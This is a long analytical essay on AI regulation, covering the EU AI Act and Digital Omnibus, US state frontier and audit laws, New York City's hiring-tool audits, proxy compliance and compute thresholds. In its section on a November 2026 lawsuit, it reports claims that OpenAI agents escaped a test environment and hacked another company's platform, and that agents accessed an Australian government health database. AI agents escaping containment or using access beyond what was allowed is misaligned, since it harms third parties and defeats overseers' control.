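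These results make it plausible that the AI Act will discourage some new products, but they are not a good guide to how many. The GDPR covered almost every app that handled personal data, including free apps whose owners had little reason to do even a weekend's work on compliance. The AI Act's expensive duties apply to a short list of uses, and businesses buy most of the affected products. The Act also should not cause many existing products to be withdrawn, because it exempts most high-risk systems already on the market.

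That exemption makes the fall in new apps the more relevant warning, because established sellers can leave their products unchanged and pay little, while newcomers must meet every requirement before their first sale.

### Whether large companies gain

David Sacks, who leads President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI chief until March 2026, calls Amodei's plan for frontier laws "regulatory capture". The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* explains the term as a dominant company shaping regulation to protect established companies instead of the public. Sacks argues that compliance imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He adds that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

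Fixed compliance costs do burden small companies more, but only if those companies have to pay them. The heaviest duties in the three state frontier laws apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted five to ten American companies that build frontier systems. A start-up that adapts an existing model to read invoices is not subject to those duties. According to the Lawfare article, Amodei also wants regulation to reduce the hurdles for companies that do not work at the frontier.

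Sacks's argument fits the EU's high-risk tier much better, because the tier has no size threshold. A company with twelve employees that sells exam-marking software must complete a conformity assessment, just as Microsoft would. The Act gives small companies some allowances, including simpler documentation and a lower ceiling on fines. But KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI Association, complained that the Act's clause on supporting innovation left out companies just above the size limit for small companies. The Omnibus has extended the existing small-business exemptions to them.

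Size thresholds can also exempt risky models. CCIA criticised both the California and the New York bills for concentrating on large developers, because a small company can build an influential and risky model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long made a similar point about models that anyone can download and modify. Exempting small developers answers Sacks but gives up some safety, while including them makes the objection about fixed costs true. Thresholds based on computing power partly avoid this choice, since a company that can afford to train a very large model can probably afford to document it, but they work less well if dangerous models become cheap to train.

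### The same work for several governments

A company that sells across borders may have to do similar work in a slightly different form for each government. In October 2025 CCIA compared California's new law with New York's bill and found that they set different reporting deadlines, penalties and definitions of serious harm.

New York's March 2026 amendments narrowed most of these differences. The reporting deadlines still differ, but a developer can satisfy both states by meeting New York's shorter one. Differences are a greater burden when following the strictest rule doesn't satisfy the others, for instance if two states require audits by different methods.

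Industry groups objected to California's 2026 AI audit laws as premature. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one law, SB 813, sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. The other, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI, opposed both. In a statement of 14 August, BSA (2026) said they "put the cart before the horse" by creating a Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechCA also called AB 1405 premature, according to a California Legislature analysis.

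By the time BSA wrote to SB 813's sponsor on 25 August, legislators had removed a proposed state standards commission and made clear that no company had to undergo an audit. BSA still objected that California was about to certify auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an outside check or what that check should examine. Applicants did not have to show any minimum experience or use independently validated methods, so the state's approval could give a weak auditor credibility.

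BSA also expected the voluntary audits to become compulsory in practice. If someone sued over harm from an AI system, the bill would treat the company's having passed an audit under an "identified" standard as relevant evidence. A cautious company might therefore buy an audit just to protect itself in court, although the bill did not explain who identified a standard or how.

The point about vague standards is strong, because companies cannot sensibly prepare for an unspecified test. The demand for experienced auditors is weaker, because auditors gain experience by auditing, and few companies will pay for audits until someone requires or recognises them. The 2029 date for the register also gives California more than two years to adopt international methods, and SB 813 requires the state to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. OpenAI supported both bills, although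 its trade association opposed them, and Governor Newsom signed them on 9 September.

Governments can reduce duplication through mutual recognition, under which each accepts the other's assessments, but these agreements can take a long time to implement. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the arrangement became fully operational for human medicines only in 2019. Even countries that share a law may apply it differently. The European AI Forum complains in *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) that EU member states enforce the same digital rules inconsistently. The EU's Digital Omnibus addresses part of this problem by giving the AI Office sole charge of more systems.

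In the United States, a single federal law could replace the state rules, but Congress has not passed one. If Congress overrode the state rules before setting its own, companies would save money mainly because they would have fewer duties.

### Paperwork in place of safety

It is easier for a company to prove that it has filled in a form than that its product is safe, so inspectors and managers may come to treat the form as the goal. Europe's cookie rules, for example, require websites to ask visitors for consent before storing tracking files. The European Commission admits that people often click any button just to reach the page, so sites can comply without visitors making a real choice. The Commission expects simpler rules to save businesses more than €800 million a year.

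Paperwork can also directly hinder safety. According to the Commission, companies must report a cyberattack separately under several EU laws while it is happening, which may discourage them from reporting promptly or fully. It proposed a single website that would pass one report to every authority concerned, and estimated that this would halve the work for most companies. The proposal is a useful reply to the critics because the authorities would still receive the information.

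The Omnibus proposal applied the same reasoning to AI when it dropped a standard template for monitoring products after sale, so that companies could design their own plans. It is harder to tell whether a change like this removes paperwork or protection. A template wastes time when it does not suit the product, but it also lets a regulator compare many companies quickly and spot any that measure nothing. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for the European Parliament, distinguishes administrative simplification from changes to the safeguards themselves and finds that the package contains both.

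### Letting companies choose the means

The most developed alternative is management-based regulation, which requires a company to identify its risks, plan how to control them, carry out the plan and keep records, but lets the company choose the controls. American seafood processors, for example, must find the points where their food could become unsafe, set limits such as a cooking temperature, check that the limits are met, and correct any failure.

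The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer argued in 2003 that management-based rules suit industries in which companies differ widely and regulators find results hard to measure. AI fits both conditions. *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), by Coglianese and Colton Crum, applies the idea to AI. It compares prescriptive rules to guardrails, which suit a road that everyone follows, and management-based rules to a leash, which allows movement as long as somebody holds the other end.

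Some evidence suggests that such rules work. Lori Bennear (2007) compared about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some in states that required manufacturers to plan how they would reduce pollution. Plants under those laws cut their toxic releases more than others did, although the states did not order any particular cut. But a factory can weigh the chemicals it releases, and American law already required plants to report the amounts. AI developers have no comparable measure of harm, so a regulator would find it harder to tell when a plan was failing.

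BSA supports laws that would require developers and deployers of high-risk AI to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. It recommends a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for these programmes. BSA is therefore asking for binding rules too, but without outside auditors.

The existing laws contain much of what these critics want. The AI Act requires a risk management system, and the state frontier laws let each large developer write its own safety framework. The disagreement is mostly about who checks the plan. A company knows its own product best, and self-assessment requires no new profession of auditors, but the company can set itself a low standard and meet it. Coglianese and Crum's leash depends on a regulator with enough staff and expertise to oversee companies, as do prescriptive rules.

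### Liability, sector regulators and resilience

Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure, so no legislature would have to predict the technology. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI they were free to slow down but should stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability.

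From 9 December 2026, the EU will make it easier for injured people to claim compensation by treating standalone software as a product under strict liability. A claimant will have to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. The new rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. They do not cover discrimination, so an applicant rejected by biased software cannot use them.

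They also depend on the kind of law Sacks wants to avoid. An EU court will presume a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. Safety rules therefore make liability more effective, because the claimant can show that the product breached a requirement instead of explaining how a neural network failed.

Other critics prefer to leave AI to the authorities that already supervise each industry. A bank regulator understands lending and already examines the models that banks use, so it can add questions about AI without making banks keep a second set of files. The EU moved in this direction when the Omnibus put machinery with AI functions under the machinery safety rules, as HaystackID describes. Sector regulators are less useful for a general-purpose model that thousands of hospitals, banks and schools share, because each would see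 the model's effects in one industry and none would have authority over its training.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) emphasise society rather than the product. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capabilities will. They value institutions as a source of stability but also want them seriously reformed. They favour a broad range of defences, of which aligning AI models with human intentions is only one, and call resilience "the most neglected component today".

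Advocates of resilience expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not depend on controlling the models. Against AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, resilience could mean repairing flawed software faster and keeping backups that an attacker cannot reach. These defences work regardless of who built the model, even if the developer is abroad and ignores American and European law.

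Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They are not arguing for deregulation. Resilience does little for someone denied a loan by a biased system, who needs a remedy against the lender. It also requires public money and coordination, which governments can postpone as easily as they postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

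## The case that binding rules are too weak

Other critics, including academic lawyers, consumer groups and AI safety campaigners, think these laws require too little. They argue that regulated companies mostly judge their own compliance, help write the standards they must meet, and lobby to narrow the law before it takes effect. Some of these critics want outside checks added to the existing duties. Others have given up on such rules and want a court to stop frontier development.

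### Companies that judge themselves

Before a high-risk system goes on sale in the EU, someone has to confirm that it meets the AI Act's requirements. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) explains who does this. Providers check their own software if it is used in hiring, education, credit, policing, migration or the courts. Once harmonised standards exist, providers of biometric systems can mostly choose between checking their own work and hiring an outside body. AI in regulated products such as medical devices normally goes to an outside body, because product law already required that. Software that helps to decide asylum claims therefore gets no independent check, although the AI in a hospital scanner normally does.

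A provider can also take its system out of the high-risk tier by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, even if it has a listed use. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who attributes the breadth of this exemption to industry lobbying.

Berendt and colleagues give two examples of harm that internal checks failed to reveal. Rotterdam used software to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations, and the software disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. In the United States, job applicants are suing Workday over screening software that they say discriminates by age, race and disability. The Workday example is weaker than the paper suggests, because the court only let applicants pursue the age claim as a group and has not found that the software discriminates. The public rarely hears about the faults that companies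 catch internally, so two public failures cannot show how often self-assessment works. Two of the paper's nine authors work for TÜV, a company that sells outside testing.

The EU could close this gap without a new statute. The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other listed uses through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law. Berendt and colleagues want Germany to press for one.

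Critics often cite the German law professor Martin Ebers on self-assessment. According to Levy and Perl, he argues that the AI Act's risk categories are rigid and that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. But his argument only partly supports stricter law, because he thinks the Act's categories do not follow the actual risk and so regulate some systems too heavily and others too lightly. In *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024), the technology trade group CCIA promoted his study as evidence of overregulation.

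### Private bodies that write the standards

Self-assessment would matter less if the law specified precisely what a provider had to achieve. The AI Act leaves most of that to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. For example, a standard might set how much more often a face-matching system may fail for one ethnic group than for another. That technical limit would also determine how much discrimination the law accepts. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2021 that standardisation is "arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur".

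Berendt and colleagues report that large international companies do most of the work on the standards committees, because they can afford to send experts. Civil society groups can comment but have no vote, and many lack the technical knowledge to take part. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. Companies may comply another way, but Ebers points out that the administrative difficulties and extra cost usually lead them to follow the standard.

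The Commission has some control, because a standard creates a presumption of compliance only once the Commission has accepted it. The Act also set up an Advisory Forum with members from industry, universities and civil society. But the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before the Act and its rules on consultation were in force. The forum did not hold its second meeting until November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), so its advice comes late for standards that companies are already waiting for.

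Even a finished standard may not include a numerical limit. Levy and Perl contrast AI law with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. None of the major AI frameworks they examine sets an acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set one for each kind of system, and testers to check statistically whether systems meet it. This could work for automatic braking, but an acceptable rate of wrongful asylum refusals is much harder to set.

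### Audits without a pass mark

Replacing self-assessment with an outside audit can make things worse if the result has no consequences. New York City's law on hiring software requires a yearly bias audit but sets no result at which an employer must stop using the software. If an auditor finds that a tool advances 30 of every 100 men and 15 of every 100 women, the employer can keep using it after publishing the figures, and can truthfully tell applicants that an independent auditor has examined it.

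Critics call this "audit washing", by analogy with greenwashing. An audit gives whatever it examines some of the auditor's credibility, and most people who hear about the audit will never read the report. A similar problem arises when an auditor checks a company only against its own policy, because a company with low standards can pass easily. BSA, a software trade group that thinks audit rules are premature, made nearly the same point when it warned that California's approval could give weak auditors credibility.

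The argument is strong against audits that nobody has to act on, but less convincing where another law attaches consequences to the results. Discrimination law still applies to the New York employer, and a rejected woman could use the published figures in court. A pass mark would be more direct, but legislators would then have to decide how much disparity or danger is too much, which most of these laws avoid doing.

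### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the AI Act, which the EU says promotes "trustworthy" AI, confuses trustworthiness with an acceptable level of risk. The Commission had concluded that a lack of trust was holding back the use of AI, so it proposed a law to make AI deserve trust. Its draft banned systems with unacceptable risks and required providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A system that passed the assessment before sale would count as trustworthy.

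Laux and colleagues object that "acceptable" is a value judgement, and that the draft mostly left it to developers, who want to sell the product. They also think trustworthiness takes time to establish and depends on continuing checks, clear communication, and whether people can hold someone to account when a decision is wrong. A welfare office might find it acceptable for its software to accuse two innocent families in every hundred. Whether those families should trust the office depends much more on how quickly it corrects the mistake.

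People can trust AI that isn't trustworthy. Laux and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on trust and public-sector AI. In a Japanese study, more people trusted an AI-assisted nursing care plan when they were told a human was still involved in the decision. An agency could therefore win trust by adding a human supervisor who has no real influence. None of the review's 33 empirical papers studied people in the EU, so the Commission had little evidence that its law would increase trust there.

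Part of this dispute is about the word "trustworthy", which the EU could stop using without changing any duty in the Act. The paper also discusses the 2021 draft, and covers only public-sector AI. The adopted Act lets people complain to an authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, and update the assessment when relevant facts change. These additions partly meet the demand for accountability, but for most listed uses the provider still decides what risk is acceptable.

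### A model of proxy compliance

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to explain how a company can satisfy every visible requirement and still do too little to prevent harm. A vendor sells an AI system to a deployer, such as a bank, and a regulator can usually punish the vendor only if evidence of harm emerges. The vendor makes two choices. One is auditability, meaning how open the system is to inspection through documents and test access. The other is mitigation, meaning how much the vendor does to prevent harm. The deployer then chooses how closely to monitor the system. The vendor's expected penalty is:

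size of the penalty × chance of harm × (chance that evidence emerges + exposure to independent audits)

To make a sale, a vendor must meet a minimum level of auditability set by the law or the buyer. More auditability would cost money and make a penalty more likely, so the vendor provides only the minimum. It then spends on mitigation until further spending would cost more than it saves in expected penalties.

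Monitoring by the deployer could fill the gap, but its value depends on how easily the deployer can switch vendors. A bank that has built its loan process around one system cannot credibly threaten to leave, so evidence of a fault gives it little power over the vendor. The bank therefore monitors less and finds less evidence, and the vendor does less to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance". The paperwork stays at the required minimum, so someone who read only the documents would see no change as the harm increased.

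In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing to prevent it. It is 37 percent with high switching costs and no independent audits. Making it easy to switch reduces it to 27 percent, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, and harm can reach zero only because the model assumes that enough effort removes all of it. The audits have a larger effect than easier switching. By the paper's formula, less than half the audit exposure in the example would eliminate the harm, however hard it was to switch.

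The same equations also support documentation requirements, because raising the minimum level of auditability makes the vendor prevent more harm. The example sets the minimum at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a minimum of about 0.92 would remove the harm without any independent audits. The model therefore gives more reason to criticise low requirements than documentation itself. It has only one vendor and leaves out reputation, and nobody has yet tested its predictions against data. Burnat and Davidson also warn that auditors and their clients may both benefit from an appearance of rigour, in which case an audit adds little.

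In the EU, a provider's own files count towards auditability, while the AI Office's power to evaluate models counts as independent checking. A November 2026 open letter to EU leaders makes a similar distinction. According to Uuk, its signatories, including three advocacy groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, say the most demanding duties on frontier models rely on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, for example about computing power and test results.

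### How the laws shrank

SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was much stricter than the law California passed a year later. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the two. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits by independent assessors and given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, that is up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones.

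SB 53 dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the duties before training. Developers must report most incidents within 15 days, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier draft let the state's attorney general update key definitions by regulation, but under the final law a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The law still requires public safety frameworks, which must also cover risks from models a company uses internally.

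Amendments weakened New York's RAISE Act after the legislature had passed it. They removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, describe how quickly New York aligned its law with California's, through an amendment introduced in January 2026 and signed in March. One change probably broadened the law, though. The original version counted a harm only if it was a probable consequence of what the developer did, while the Californian approach requires only a foreseeable and material risk.

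The EU's Digital Omnibus changed the law's substance as well as its dates. It allowed more companies to use simpler documentation, made registration easier for systems that providers classify as outside the high-risk tier, and moved AI in machinery to the machinery rules. The delay also narrows the law, because products already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt, and that exemption now covers another sixteen months of new products for listed uses.

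This record shows that legislators repeatedly made concessions before companies had any experience of complying, though some of the cuts may have been justified. Critics of SB 1047 said that full shutdown was technically infeasible and that requiring it would hinder open-source models, whose developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Sponsors may also ask for more than they expect to get, so comparing the first draft with the final law can exaggerate how much was given up.

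### What defenders of the laws reply

Defenders can point to Illinois, which required yearly outside audits of large frontier developers ten months after California passed a law without them. This is good evidence that one state can adopt a duty another has dropped. But the Illinois audits do not start until 2028, and the state did not adopt SB 1047's penalties or its requirements for developers before they train a model.

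They can also say that the Omnibus left the EU's duties on general-purpose models in place. The evidence here is stronger because officials are already using the law. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, whether these affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. But the Commission has not yet fined either company or restricted a model, so it has not yet shown that it can force a change.

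The most ambitious reply is that a weak law builds the institutions that a stronger one will need. A reporting duty gives officials a reason to hire experts and a record of incidents to learn from. American drug law offers some support. The FDA held up thalidomide with limited powers, and Congress later strengthened them, but only after disasters. There is little evidence so far that AI law will develop this way, and Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before the original had built any institutions.

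### Licensing or a halt

Some critics conclude that no set of reporting and audit duties will be enough. Some of them want regulators to license frontier models before training and release, as *Certified Safe* proposes. Others want development to stop.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

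Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. It begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs say OpenAI took days to notice. The complaint lists other cases in which AI agents acted without human direction, including one in which agents accessed an Australian government health database. It also quotes the companies' leaders, including Amodei, who estimated a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs argue that the companies do not understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them.

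The practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No statute bans either by name, so the plaintiffs are asking the court to go well beyond what any legislature has done. They have a stronger claim over the hacking incidents, because breaking into computers is already illegal, but a judge could respond with a narrower order, such as one on how companies contain their agents during tests. Private plaintiffs under this statute must also show that they lost money or property. When the suit was filed, no court had ruled on any of its claims. An order against these five companies would not bind other developers.

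Licensing and a halt rest on different beliefs about testing. Licensing makes sense if a developer can produce convincing evidence that a model is safe. The plaintiffs deny that anyone can do this for frontier systems today. If they are right, an honest licensing authority would have to refuse every application, and licensing would have the same effect as a halt until the science improved.

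## Whether AI systems can be sorted reliably into risk tiers

The company that would owe these duties usually has to decide first which tier a system belongs to. A tool that reads job applications, scores each applicant out of 100 and ranks them for a recruiter falls fairly clearly into the high-risk tier under EU law. In New York City, how the law treats the tool depends on how much weight the employer gives the score. If the tool runs on a general-purpose model, that model is subject to separate rules, which start from the amount of computation used to train it.

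### How the AI Act classifies a hiring tool

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act covers only software that infers from its input how to produce an output. A tool that learned from past hiring decisions meets this definition. A spreadsheet that adds ten points for a degree and five for each year of experience falls outside the Act, even if it rejects the same applicants, because people wrote all of its rules.

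The provider then checks the list of banned practices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the newest ban, on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell systems built to produce such material, or ordinary image generators that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards, so whether a generator is legal can depend on its filters.

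The hiring tool would probably be illegal if it judged applicants' emotions from their faces in a video interview, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. On the Commission's reading, the ban does not cover judging enthusiasm from a cover letter, because typed text is not biometric data.

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or is such a product itself, and that law requires an outside assessment. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to leave out software that only assists users or improves convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The change applies from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. In a lift, software that stops the doors closing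 on a passenger is a safety component, while software that shortens waiting times usually is not. Engineers can test what happens when software fails, so the part of the definition about failure should be fairly reliable, but the rest depends on what the provider intended.

The hiring tool is high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the courts. Recruitment is one of these uses, including software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The European Commission considers an almost identical ranking tool high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. Adding a human to the process is therefore not enough to take a tool out of the tier.

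The provider defines a system's purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider could abuse this by writing "not for hiring" in its terms of service while still selling to recruiters. The European Commission says such a disclaimer fails if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. It would also treat a broadly useful assistant as high-risk if the provider does not consistently rule out high-risk uses.

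If the provider rules out use in hiring but an employer sets up the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the employer has changed the system's purpose. It therefore becomes the system's provider and takes on a provider's duties. This is logical, but a small company that pastes forty CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to suspect that it may have become the provider of a high-risk AI system.

### The exemption for minor tasks

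Article 6(3) exempts systems that have a listed use but do not materially influence a decision. The Omnibus left its conditions unchanged. The provider does not have to estimate how much harm the system could do. It has to show that the system is meant for at least one of four things:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the job applied for
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
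- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
- preparing material for an assessment, such as indexing files

The exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning they use personal data to evaluate things like reliability or performance at work. The ranking tool does this, so it stays in the high-risk tier. Software that schedules interviews is exempt. So is software that checks whether a lawyer is on the bar's official register, because it reports a fact without evaluating the applicant.

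Small differences in design can determine whether other hiring software counts as high-risk. In the European Commission's examples, a program that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt. If the program chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk. A database that organises CVs for recruiters to search is exempt, but a tool that searches CVs for suitable people and produces a shortlist is high-risk. Search software usually puts the best match first, so it is hard to say when a page of results becomes a shortlist.

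A system's risk tier also depends on who uses it. A program that ranks vacancies for job seekers falls outside the listed use if they run it themselves, but it is high-risk if an employment agency uses it to suggest vacancies to them. The distinction is reasonable because the agency controls some of their access to work, but nobody could draw it by examining the code.

A provider might also try to split the ranking tool into modules that separately extract skills, compare them with the job and sort the results. The Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially influences the decision, and it takes the same approach to AI agents that work together.

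These examples are all provisional. The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the European Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Providers of ordinary hiring software can already classify it with some confidence, but providers of borderline products may wait years for a ruling.

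### Where the employer's account decides

New York City's Local Law 144 covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on it heavily enough. Under the city's rules, quoted in Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), this means the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. The table applies this test and the AI Act to the same ranking tool.

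| How the employer uses the score | New York City | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone who scores below 60 | Covered | High-risk |
| Score counts 40%, interview 35%, work test 25% | Covered | High-risk |
| Score counts 30%, interview 40%, work test 30% | Not covered | High-risk |
| Interview normally decides, but a low score can overrule it | Covered | High-risk |

The EU result stays the same because the Commission requires only that a tool intended for recruitment appreciably influence the decision. New York's narrower test exempts employers who barely look at the score, so two companies could use the same software on an applicant and only one would have to commission a bias audit.

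Official weights may not match how an employer makes decisions. If 2,000 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 100 applications with the highest scores, the employer may sincerely say that the interview counts most, even though the recruiter ruled out 1,900 people by score alone. The city could argue that the employer relied solely on the score at that stage, but it would first have to find out how the recruiter chose which applications to read.

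### What a missing audit proves

Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers were complying with the law. They drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, made up largely of companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for the required audit reports and notices as a determined applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

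Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. The result was similar among the 267 employers that were hiring in the city at the time, with 14 reports and 12 notices.

The researchers give seven reasons why a search might find nothing, so the results don't show that about 95 percent of these employers were breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may have emailed the notice to applicants, or put the documents where the students did not find them. Employers in any of these four situations could be complying. Others may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and then withheld it because the results could help someone sue. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had done this.

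Nobody outside the company can tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance", meaning that the public lacks the information to know whether a silent employer has broken the law.

The employers' replies suggest the definition matters a great deal. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. The published audits are not a reliable count of covered employers either, because one company posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

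The sample leans towards professional jobs, so it may not represent warehouses or retail chains. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The main problem is that nobody knows how many employers use a covered tool, and a larger study with the same method would not solve it. Without that number, researchers cannot calculate a compliance rate or tell whether the published audits, nearly all favourable, are typical.

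This is more a flaw in how New York wrote its law than proof that hiring tools can't be classified. An official who knew how an employer used a tool's scores could often apply the three-part test in a few minutes. But the employer has that information, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

### Sorting models by computing power

For general-purpose models, the tier depends mainly on the computation used in training. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of it:

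training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually words or parts of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. But it is just over a third of California's threshold of 10^26, so California does not treat it as a frontier model. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

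The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many models is a fraction of them. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same text, which is below both thresholds. Developers also train models further after this stage, for example by rewarding them for success on practice tasks. This adds operations that are harder for outsiders to estimate.

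Training computation is still a convenient measure for sorting models into risk tiers. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so the law can impose duties in advance. Officials can check the developer's figure against the chips and electricity it bought. Two people with the same records should reach nearly the same number, whereas they might disagree about whether a hiring tool "materially influences" a decision. Larger training runs have also generally produced more capable models.

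The link between computation and danger is getting weaker, though. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with far less computation. Under the AI Act's recitals, the computation used to generate training data counts toward the small model's total, but this can be a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the large model.

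Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If they halved it every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 6 × 10^24 in 2030, so a model with that ability could stay below both thresholds. As chips got cheaper, more unremarkable models would exceed the thresholds.

The thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses when it runs. A model that reasons at length, or many copies of it working together, can solve problems that the model fails to solve when it answers immediately. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a million tokens of reasoning would take roughly 8 × 10^17 operations, about one 45-millionth of the computation used to train it. Customers can buy this extra ability long after the law has classified the model.

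### Correcting a wrong classification

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it meets a computing threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, but it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It considers evidence such as test results, the number of users, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission could use this power to deal with a dangerous distilled model if officials notice it. They are most likely to notice it after release, when evidence about users and performance becomes available.

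California's law gives officials no similar power over individual models. Its $500 million revenue test is easy to apply, but a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train a very capable model and face only the lighter duties. Anthropic has proposed an alternative test based on research spending, which would narrow this gap.

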